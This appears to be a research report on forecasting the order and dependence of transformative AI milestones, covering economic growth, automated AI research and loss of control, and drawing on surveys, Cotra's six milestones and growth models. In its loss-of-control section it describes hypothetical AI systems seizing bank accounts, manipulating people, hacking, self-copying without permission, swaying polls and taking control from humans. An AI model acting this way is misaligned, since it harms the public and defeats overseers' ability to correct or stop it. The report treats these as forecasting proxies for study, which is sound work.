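# Forecasting the order and dependence of transformative AI milestones

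## What a joint forecast says that a single AGI date does not

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Most forecasts about AI give a date for AGI, the year by which the forecaster thinks it is as likely as not to exist. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a change would involve many events, which might happen at different times. AI systems might take over AI research, scientific discovery might speed up, the economy might grow several times faster than it does now, and people might lose control of the systems they have built. Each of these is a milestone, a defined event in the development or effects of AI that someone can date or record as not having happened. A joint forecast gives probabilities for the dates of several milestones in combination,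 including the chance that some never happen.

An official may have to prepare a country for job losses, much faster science and loss of control of AI, all from one budget. Retraining schemes can grow as layoffs show up in the statistics, but rules for AI companies do little good if they take effect after people have lost control of the systems. The official therefore needs to know which milestone is likely to come first and how much warning it would give of the others. A forecast of "AGI by 2035" provides neither. For example, unemployment figures can serve as an alarm for loss of control if mass layoffs come years before AI becomes hard to control, but not if control is lost first.

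In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that safety measures should respond to what AI can do, because a dangerous ability can matter before many people use it. Labour and education policy, they argue, can wait for economic data. They also cite 2024 war games in which players' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

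### Three families of milestone

The economic family includes widespread job losses and very fast growth. The scientific family includes breakthroughs in fields such as medicine and mathematics. It also includes AI research automation, where AI does the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human contribution. This milestone is special because it could speed up everything else. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Exact definitions require much more work.

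The dates of these milestones could be far apart. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it has measurable effects on society. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. The lag for AI may be shorter, because software spreads much faster than electric motors and sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

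Survey answers show how much the choice of milestone matters. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap may reflect a belief that people will keep certain jobs for reasons other than skill. Some of it probably comes from careless answering. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, objects to the gap because occupations are just bundles of tasks.

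AI has already reached major milestones in mathematics without a large effect on the economy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared old forecasts with events. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Yet GDP and employment had shown no large effect by then, much as most forecasters had expected. Someone who had treated "AI matches the best mathematicians" and "AI transforms the economy" as one event would have been badly wrong about one of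 them.

### What separate forecasts leave open

A marginal forecast is a probability distribution for the date of one milestone on its own. It may include a probability of never, which is the chance that the milestone does not happen within the period considered. Dependence is the degree to which learning about one milestone should change the forecast for another. It can arise from a shared cause, as when cheaper computing brings both automated research and job losses closer, or because one milestone helps or blocks another. An order probability is the probability that one milestone arrives before another. A milestone that arrives counts as earlier than one that never does.

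Even good marginal forecasts, one per milestone, don't determine the order of the milestones or how they depend on each other. Suppose a forecaster gives AI research automation (A) a 50% chance by 2035 and very fast economic growth (B) a 30% chance. The probability that both happen by then could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

The answer cannot be more than 30%, because every future with both milestones in it is a future with B in it. It can be as low as zero, because 50% and 30% add up to less than 100% and so leave room for the two milestones to avoid each other completely. For any two probabilities *a* and *b*, the general rule is

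max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(*a*, *b*).

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. They tighten as the milestones become more likely. If the chances are 80% and 70%, for example, the chance of both is at least 50%. If A and B are independent, so that news of one is no evidence about the other, the chance of both is the product of their separate chances, which is 15% for A and B.

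| Relation between A and B | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Chance of B if A happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Independent | 15% | 35% | 15% | 35% | 30% |
| B happens only with A | 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% | 60% |

All three rows have the same marginal forecasts. The top row might describe a world in which automated research leads to a ban or a disaster before growth can take off, and the bottom row a world in which very fast growth is impossible without automated research. Once A has happened, an official should put the chance of B by 2035 at 0% in the first world and 60% in the second. The chance that neither milestone arrives by 2035 ranges from 20% to 50% across the rows, which matters to anyone worried about preparing too early.

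Two milestones can also have identical marginal forecasts even though one is much more likely to come first. Suppose mass job losses are equally likely to come in each of the ten years from 2030 to 2039. Loss of control always comes one year later, except that when job losses come in 2039, loss of control comes in 2030. This exception is artificial, but it keeps the dates for loss of control spread evenly over the same ten years. Each milestone then has a 10% chance of falling in any given year, so the two marginal forecasts are identical. Job losses still come first with 90% probability, and when they do, they give exactly one year's warning of loss of control.

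If job losses instead follow loss of control by a year, with the same wrap-around, both marginal forecasts stay the same. But the probability that job losses come first falls from 90% to 10%, and the unemployment figures go from a good warning to a nearly worthless one. If the two dates were independent, each milestone would have a 45% chance of coming first, and there would be a 10% chance of both occurring in the same year.

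In this example, adding the average gap between the dates or their correlation to the two marginal forecasts would still not show which milestone is more likely to come first. The average gap is zero in both versions, because nine gaps of one year cancel a single gap of nine years the other way. The correlation, a measure from −1 to 1 of how closely two quantities move together, is about 0.45 in both.

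Marginal forecasts can settle the order on their own, as when A is certain to come before 2030 and B is certain not to, but published AI forecasts are generally far too wide for that. A third milestone makes the problem worse. Leaving ties aside, there are then sixteen possible histories: one in which nothing arrives, three in which a single milestone does, six in which two arrive in some order, and six in which all three do. Three marginal forecasts are far from enough to determine the probabilities of these histories.

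### Where single-date forecasts stood in late 2026

Expert panels are one source of dates. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project of monthly surveys, in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Members of the public and superforecasters answer the same questions. Superforecasters are generalist forecasters with a verified record of high accuracy on earlier questions. Most of those on the panel qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government-funded forecasting tournament.

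LEAP's eighth survey, which ran in April and May 2026, asked about AGI directly. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

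The widely quoted date of 2050 is easy to misread because it applies only if AGI arrives this century, to which panelists gave a median probability of 80%. Multiplying by that 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the even-odds date moves to about 2057. These figures are rough because the panelist with the median probability need not be the one with the median date. The question also asked whether more than half of LEAP's panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, which makes it partly a forecast of opinion. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after an error over a question framed this way.

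By November, modellers, who derive dates from trends and explicit assumptions, were forecasting far earlier dates. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The group changed its forecast mainly because of a report from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. From that report, the group calculated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of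 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model-based forecast had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That is a good reason to revise the model, but also a reason not to rely too heavily on the new dates.

Forecasting platforms, which pool predictions from anyone who takes part, fell in between. In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for a general one. 80,000 Hours reports that the second forecast was 2033 in February. It also criticises that forecast's definition of general AI, which requires robotic skills but not the ability to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas.

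Differences in definition seem to explain only a small part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The modellers' target, an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, requires at least as much ability as LEAP's AGI. LEAP's cost limit and its need for the panel's agreement might account for a few years, and the panel answered six months earlier, before METR's report. Most of the remaining gap looks like real disagreement about the pace of progress.

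No group has a track record that settles whose forecasts to trust. AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill in forecasting, while superforecasters have that skill but lack the technical knowledge. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had, which counts in favour of the faster forecasts, at least for capabilities. But the modellers' confidence rests heavily on AI research and coding. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) warns that coding is a shrinking part of what staff at AI companies do, so messier work could lag by many years.

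Even if everyone agreed on a date for AGI, the official would still not know whether layoffs will come before loss of control, or what to expect of the economy once AGI exists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on LEAP's panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "rapid" means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing at only 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. So these experts do not assume that AI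 as capable as the best humans by 2030 would lead to very fast growth, even two decades later.

### The steps of a joint forecast

Getting from separate dates to a joint forecast takes several kinds of work, roughly in this order:

1. Define the milestones tightly enough that people could later agree on whether each one happened, and which came first.
2. Weigh the arguments about order: whether AI research, other science or the wider economy changes first, and whether loss of control could come before rapid growth.
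3. Write conditional questions, which ask for the probability of one event supposing that another has, or has not, happened, and study how expert panels have answered questions like them.
4. Join the marginal forecasts into one. A copula, a function that combines separate forecasts with a chosen dependence, can do this. A simulation model does it differently, by generating whole histories in which the milestones arrive in some order or fail to arrive.
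5. Look for further evidence on forecasting platforms and prediction markets.
6. Combine the results, check that the probabilities are consistent with one another, then score and update them as events come in.

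## Defining milestones so that their order can be settled

Two people can agree about everything that happened between 2027 and 2040 and still disagree about which milestone came first. They may date the milestones differently, or their definitions may be unclear about what counts. Both problems are much easier to fix before anyone makes a forecast.

### Four clocks

The stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish give most milestones three possible dates: existence, use (by some stated share of firms or people) and visible effect in official statistics. A fourth is the public date, when outsiders first see convincing evidence of the ability. Here is an invented history:

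| Clock | AI that can run AI research | AI that can do most office work |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | 2030 | 2031 |
| Shown publicly | 2033 | 2032 |
| Widely used | 2033 | 2034 |
| Visible in statistics | 2037 | 2035 |

In this history, a company hides its automated researchers for three years, and layoffs show up in official statistics before the results of faster research do. Automated research therefore comes first by existence and by use, but automated office work comes first by public evidence and in the statistics. A forecaster who mixes these criteria, dating research by existence and office work by statistics, turns a one-year lead for research into a five-year lead.

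That mixture is common, because people tend to date research milestones by what a system can do and economic milestones by official figures. This favors "research first" by the length of the delay between a system gaining an ability and the effects appearing in statistics. The delay could be long. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone a company might reach in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Some decisions call for mixing the two methods, since an official planning retraining cares about actual layoffs, but the forecaster has to state which method dates each milestone.

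Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" that doesn't specify which date counts. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold when it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with automation as a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, the company declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. An expectation can come well before any of the four dates, and two observers could honestly date it months apart.

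Measurement error also makes milestones hard to date. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was running at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. On the central estimates, the rate of progress has doubled, but AI alone has not yet doubled it. The range is too wide to date either milestone confidently.

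### Economic growth

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, which she discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021), counts AI as transformative if using it everywhere it was profitable would make the world economy grow about ten times faster. Because this definition depends on what AI could do if it were used that widely, no statistic can settle whether the milestone has been reached. The threshold also depends on the baseline growth rate, since ten times 2% is 20% and ten times 3.5% is 35%.

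In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call growth explosive when gross world product, the world economy's total output after inflation, exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes recoveries from a slump. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and it then rose to 95, growth would be 36%, but output would still be below its peak. The threshold is about as clear as a milestone can be, because official figures can settle whether it has been reached. It is also extreme, since 30% growth doubles output in under three years, and the economy could change enormously without reaching it.

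Making an idea measurable can also change it. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), experts named events that would shift their estimates of extinction risk from AI, and the researchers turned these into forecasting questions. One expert suggested a "doubling of economic growth rate due to AI". The finished question requires American or EU output in some year up to 2030 to exceed 115% of its earlier peak, and software and information services to make up more than 15% of US output. Doubling American growth would bring it to roughly 5%, well below the 15% rise in output that the question requires. The software condition presumably stands in for "due to AI", but it would exclude a boom that AI caused through robots or new drugs.

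### Research and scientific discovery

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Companies are unlikely ever to face that choice, so forecasters have to infer from something measurable whether an AI meets the definition. The group originally used METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. They concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In the earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because a single new model impressed him. That revision may well have been sensible,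 but the definition of an Automated Coder had not changed.

In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR used a more measurable milestone, a threefold acceleration in effective compute, which combines spending on computing power with improvements in algorithms. The increase in effective compute between two models is how many times more computing power the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer model, using the older algorithms and about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed only half as much for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

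The milestone happens if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. This threefold speed-up would cube the annual growth factor, not triple it. If effective compute had grown fourfold a year over those six years, the milestone would require 64-fold growth a year for two years.

The phrase "match the newer one" is the weak point. No single benchmark can compare a weak model directly with a far stronger one, and an older measure, how well a model predicts text, misses gains from later training in reasoning. METR resorted to a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Some of the forecasters still seem to have understood the terms differently. Companies could also reach the milestone without automating any research, by buying far more hardware.

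Solving a famous problem seems easier to define as a milestone, because the problem is public and a proof is either right or wrong, but forecasters can still disagree about the date. For the Millennium Prize Problem that AI seems to have solved in September 2026, they could use the day the system found the argument, the day someone posted it, or the day checkers finished reviewing it. Waiting for the prize would add at least two years under the Clay Institute's rules.

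Milestones in experimental science are harder to settle. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Nobel committees often take decades to honour a discovery, so settling the question in 2030 would require a panel to decide what counts as "Nobel-level". Being able to make such a discovery is also a weaker milestone than having made one.

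### Cotra's six milestones and self-sufficient AI

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, an essay in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) warns that changing a milestone's definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Her own earlier definition of "full automation of AI R&D", for example, required that firing the leading company's entire technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, a threshold she calls pretty arbitrary.

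Her replacement definition is based on the share of a field's output that would be lost if the people vanished (*h*) and the share that would be lost if the machines vanished (*a*). The two need not add up to 100%. In farming, losing modern machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but losing the people would cut them by 100%, because tractors need people to operate them.

Cotra applies three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, which covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. The timings are her guesses from April 2026.

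| Threshold | Meaning | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy (*h* < 100%) | Machines alone can make some progress | Within a couple of years, possibly already | After research supremacy |
| Parity (*a* > *h*) | Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people | Another couple of years | As robots and factories spread |
| Supremacy (*h* < 0) | Output would rise without the people | Within another year | Later still |

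Added up, Cotra's guesses put research parity around 2030 and research supremacy around 2031. She would probably give earlier dates now, since she wrote in November that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year.

The grid makes other definitions easier to compare. An Automated Coder is parity in coding. The "superhuman AI researcher" in the AI Futures Project's forecasts is a stronger version of research parity, because the AIs must beat the best human team in the world, not just the company's own staff. If it arrives in 2027, as that group expects, the company must have reached research parity by then.

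The grid does not provide a way to observe the thresholds, because nobody will remove all the people to test them. Cotra accepts that the world will probably not notice when AIs reach research adequacy, since no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

Cotra proposed a more vivid milestone in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, with the robots, chip factories and power supply they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. The AIs would need the necessary skills, and people would need to have already put them to work throughout the supply chain. Cotra considers this second requirement an advantage because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who doesn't expect this has a real disagreement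 with her about the future. She thinks self-sufficiency is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives AI that doesn't need humans less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the probability of never at 10 or 20%, mainly because robots take so long to become cheap, durable and easy to repair. Since the definition is concrete, the two clearly disagree about what will happen, not about what the term means. But the milestone may come late for policy purposes. Cotra suggests weaker versions, such as an AI population that needs only a thousand unskilled people, directed through earpieces. Lee thinks the number would be more like tens of millions. Even the full version would be hard to date, since Cotra expects a period in which a few people still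 do odd jobs along the supply chain and nobody knows whether the AIs could manage without them.

### Loss of control

For safety, the most important date is the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to prevent a loss of control, whether or not they have noticed. Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that it could come before any great acceleration in the economy. Nobody can observe it. Everything might look normal on the day, and historians would have to judge later whether people could still have changed course, though in the worst cases nobody would be left to do so.

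Forecasters therefore use stand-ins, and McCaslin and colleagues wrote several. Their "administrative disempowerment" question covers events up to 2030, and any one of these would be enough:

- AI systems cut off at least 1% of a country's population from all or much of their money for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP.
- They keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election in a liberal democracy.
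- They restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents, or the internet access of more than 10% of the population, for three months.
- They legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

Someone could check whether these conditions had been met, but much of what they describe could happen without any loss of control. For scale, the researchers mention that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts over possible financial crime in 2019/20. If AI had flagged every account, each had belonged to a different person and all had stayed frozen for a year, the freezes would have affected about 1.2% of the population, which is enough to meet the conditions. A government that deliberately used AI to ban its opponents from travelling would also meet them, although it would be in full control of the system. The expert behind the question had also specified significant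 harm and an inadequate response, but the researchers left both out of the conditions.

The "power-seeking" question has the opposite problem. It requires that by 2050 developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $5 million, after it has, for example, taken over a bank account, manipulated people, hacked something or copied itself without permission. The milestone's date is therefore the date when developers respond. If they never notice what the AI did, the outcome would be recorded as "never", even in some of the worst futures.

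Another question, which a poll can resolve, is whether more than 60% of the public in the three richest countries would agree in 2050 that a particular AI has more control over the world than the richest country's government. An AI with that much control could presumably influence the poll.

All of these are warning signs, which could come before a loss of control, after it or without it. A forecaster who uses one as a milestone should name that specific sign, and separately estimate how likely a loss of control is if the sign appears and if it doesn't.

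### Nested milestones and a warning from surveys

When one milestone logically implies another, the definitions alone fix their order. In Cotra's grid, machines cannot account for more than all of a field's output, so *a* is never above 100%. Parity (*a* > *h*) therefore implies adequacy (*h* < 100%), and the probability that parity has arrived by any given date cannot exceed the probability that adequacy has. Supremacy implies parity as long as losing the machines would do some harm.

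An AI population that kills everyone and survives must be self-sufficient by the time everyone is dead. Loss of control could still come before self-sufficiency, because AI systems could take control while relying on people for physical work.

A forecast that puts adequacy before parity contains no information about the future, but nested pairs are still useful for checking whether respondents understood the questions. One striking case is the survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts first published in 2024. According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, 2,778 authors from top AI conferences took part. Their median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for "full automation of labour", defined as machines being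 able to do the same for every *occupation*.

As 80,000 Hours points out, occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet its median date is later. Sarma and colleagues interpret full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain the later date. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. Both medians had moved a long way since the previous year's survey, which gave 2164 for full automation and 2060 for high-level machine intelligence, but the contradiction remained.

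Comparing medians from two differently worded questions can therefore produce a logically impossible order. Sarma and colleagues still treated this survey as the latest large one in early 2026, but its answers date from 2023, so they are now better evidence about the effects of wording than about AI. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post, describes a larger effect in a 2023 survey on existential risk, where a change of wording altered the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000.

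### Ties, windows and milestones that block others

No one will be able to name the exact day AI research became automated, so forecasters date milestones by windows such as quarters or years. Two milestones tie if they fall in the same window, and wider windows produce more ties. If two independent milestones are each equally likely to arrive at any time in a decade, as in the earlier job-loss example, they tie 10% of the time with one-year windows and 50% of the time with five-year windows. Monthly windows would cut ties to under 1%, but that precision would be false if experts could not date one of the milestones to within a year. It is better to choose a window that suits the milestone that is harder to date, and to forecast "same window" as a separate outcome.

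Some milestones are also defined over a period, such as a year of fast growth or two years of rapid gains in effective compute. Dating one milestone from the start of its period and another from the end can reverse their order. Using the end for both is simplest, because that is when the condition is first met.

One milestone may also prevent another. If people lose control of AI in 2032 and the economy never takes off, loss of control came first and the date for explosive growth is "never". If the economy does take off but nobody is left to measure it, the date is "unknown", and recording it as "never" would make growth after a loss of control look less likely than it is. This could happen because Erdil and Besiroglu require figures from statistical agencies working in conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, and a world run by AI might have no such agencies. Physical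 measures may be more reliable than GDP. In its pilot survey, METR used a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year as a sign of extreme change.

### A checklist and a rewritten definition

Before asking anyone for a probability, check that each definition does the following:

- It names one of the four clocks, and any comparison across clocks is deliberate.
- It gives a number, a baseline, a data source and a person or panel to settle disputes.
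- It does not require anyone to judge what would have happened otherwise, or leaves that to a separate question.
- It has a single deadline. McCaslin and colleagues list one question under 2037 although its conditions run to 2050.
- It has rules for ties, for missing data and for what happens if another milestone gets in the way.
- No past event that plainly should not count would have met it.

The expert's "doubling of economic growth rate due to AI" fails nearly all of these. A better version might be:

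> For two calendar years running, US real GDP is at least 5% above its highest level in any earlier year. The milestone's date is the end of the second year, and the deadline is the end of 2060. The milestone is settled using the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's figures as they stand twelve months later. If comparable figures no longer exist, a panel named in advance decides from energy use and other records, and may answer "unknown".

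The 5% figure is roughly double American growth in the 2010s. The US economy grew by about 6% in 2021, which would have satisfied a looser definition, but it was recovering from the pandemic and was only about 4% larger than in 2019. The comparison with the earlier peak excludes 2021, and the two-year requirement excludes any single unusual year. A boom not caused by AI would still count, so the panel should separately judge how much of the growth came from AI.

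## Weighing whether AI research, science or the wider economy changes first

Many people at AI companies expect AI to take over AI research first and to change everything else as a result. Others expect AI to spread through ordinary jobs long before it can run research by itself. The two groups disagree about what research work involves and how quickly an economy can make use of a new ability. A forecaster should consider both questions, and what has happened so far, before assigning probabilities to the possible orders.

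### The case for AI research coming first

The research-first argument has five steps, and a forecaster could doubt any of them:

1. AI research is digital. Nearly all of it happens on computers, so AI can do it without robots or laboratories.
2. Much of it is quick to check. A new training method either raises a model's score or it doesn't, and fast feedback makes a skill easier to train.
3. The companies that own the models also employ the researchers. They know the work, have years of records of it and need few permissions to automate it.
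4. Automated researchers would improve AI, including themselves, so progress would speed up.
5. The improved AI could then take over other science and most other jobs.

Evidence for the early steps usually comes from coding. METR's time horizon, the length in human working time of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites these figures and argues that AI already automates a major component of AI research, since engineers increasingly rely on AI to write tests and check code as well as write it.

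Step 4 depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of all the research done so far yields some number of doublings of software efficiency, *r*. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who do more research. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, each one takes longer and the acceleration fades, even with no people slowing the research down.

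### The case for broad automation first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett set out the opposing case in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

Erdil and Barnett looked at the 14 tasks that an official US list gives for medical scientists. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, such as writing grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. The other four involve work such as preparing tissue samples, using equipment and directing long studies. An AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, so Erdil and Barnett expect companies to automate a large share of ordinary work before AI can fully take over research. In their view, several disruptive waves of job losses would come before any explosive growth.

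They also argue that research is worth less than people assume. By their estimate, research and development added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, roughly a fifth of the total growth in output per hour of about 1.9% a year. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment. The country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so the larger market is for AI that does ordinary work.

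Economic history gives this some support. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, consider what would have happened if American businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while the machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. They estimate that at least 87% of later productivity growth, after allowing for extra labour and equipment, would not have happened. By this estimate, spreading machines to more tasks mattered far more than improving them at a few. The estimate is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's account of when machines took over each task, and because a different assumption about how tasks combine lowers it to 57%.

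Erdil and Barnett have a separate objection to a runaway in AI research. They think a runaway would be about as likely as not if only researchers' effort mattered, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, a shortage of either input eventually holds back output, however plentiful the other is. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. With a similar value in AI research, the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research itself.

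Defenders of the research-first view have several replies:

- AI researchers earn so much that replacing them would pay even if the AI were expensive to run.
- Research depends on its best ideas, so an AI that is occasionally brilliant and often wrong could be useful there long before anyone would trust it with surgery.
- AI could also speed up the design of chips, which would ease the shortage of computing power.
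- Governments competing for military advantage might automate research on AI, chips and weapons first, even if automating ordinary jobs would add more to GDP.

These replies are much stronger for AI research than for science in general. The list of medical scientists' tasks is good evidence about medicine but weak evidence about AI research, because AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples. This is a reason to forecast AI research and laboratory science as separate milestones. The argument about value is weak evidence about order, because AI companies can automate their own research while selling AI for office work, so research could come first even if it is the less valuable use.

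### Why growth can lag behind ability

If AI takes over AI research in 2028, economic growth might still not rise for years. The main reason economists give is "weak links", meaning that when output requires many different tasks, the ones that improve most slowly hold back the rest. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, retells Charles Jones's example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost because one part failed. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers now have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but their users, who still have to decide what to compute, are not 100 million times more productive.

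Jones and Tonetti work out an extreme case. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This is how much output would rise for three values of σ:

| σ | Infinitely productive software (2% of GDP) | Infinitely productive cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
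|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, at which even infinite productivity in all cognitive work would raise output by less than 20%. At an elasticity of 1 or above, the gain has no limit. The answer therefore depends heavily on this elasticity, which nobody has measured in an economy with very capable AI. The formula also holds the output of every other task fixed. In practice, many people who lost office jobs would move into other work, which would raise output further.

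In their full model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If automation continues at the pace seen in American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth did not accelerate, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In an earlier version of the paper, output was 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026).

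In one simulation, if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. No real economy would reach infinite income. The simulation also starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice the usual American rate, so it overestimated growth from the start.

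In the model, whether growth is slow or explosive depends on Φ, the strength with which extra output feeds back into further automation. In the version without permanently human tasks or complete automation, growth explodes when Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 from business as a whole and 2.06 from computers. A modest error in measuring past automation would therefore be enough to raise the lower estimate above 1, although with Φ only slightly above 1, explosive growth would take many decades to build up.

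*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists and AI companies to weak links. Another critic, Bayesian Investor (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he expects automation much earlier than Jones does. On that view, weak links exist but don't last long.

To keep their model manageable, Jones and Tonetti assume that producing ideas takes the same mix of tasks as producing everything else, so AI automates research and ordinary work together. A forecaster can use the model to estimate how far growth might lag behind AI's abilities, but not the chance that AI research changes first.

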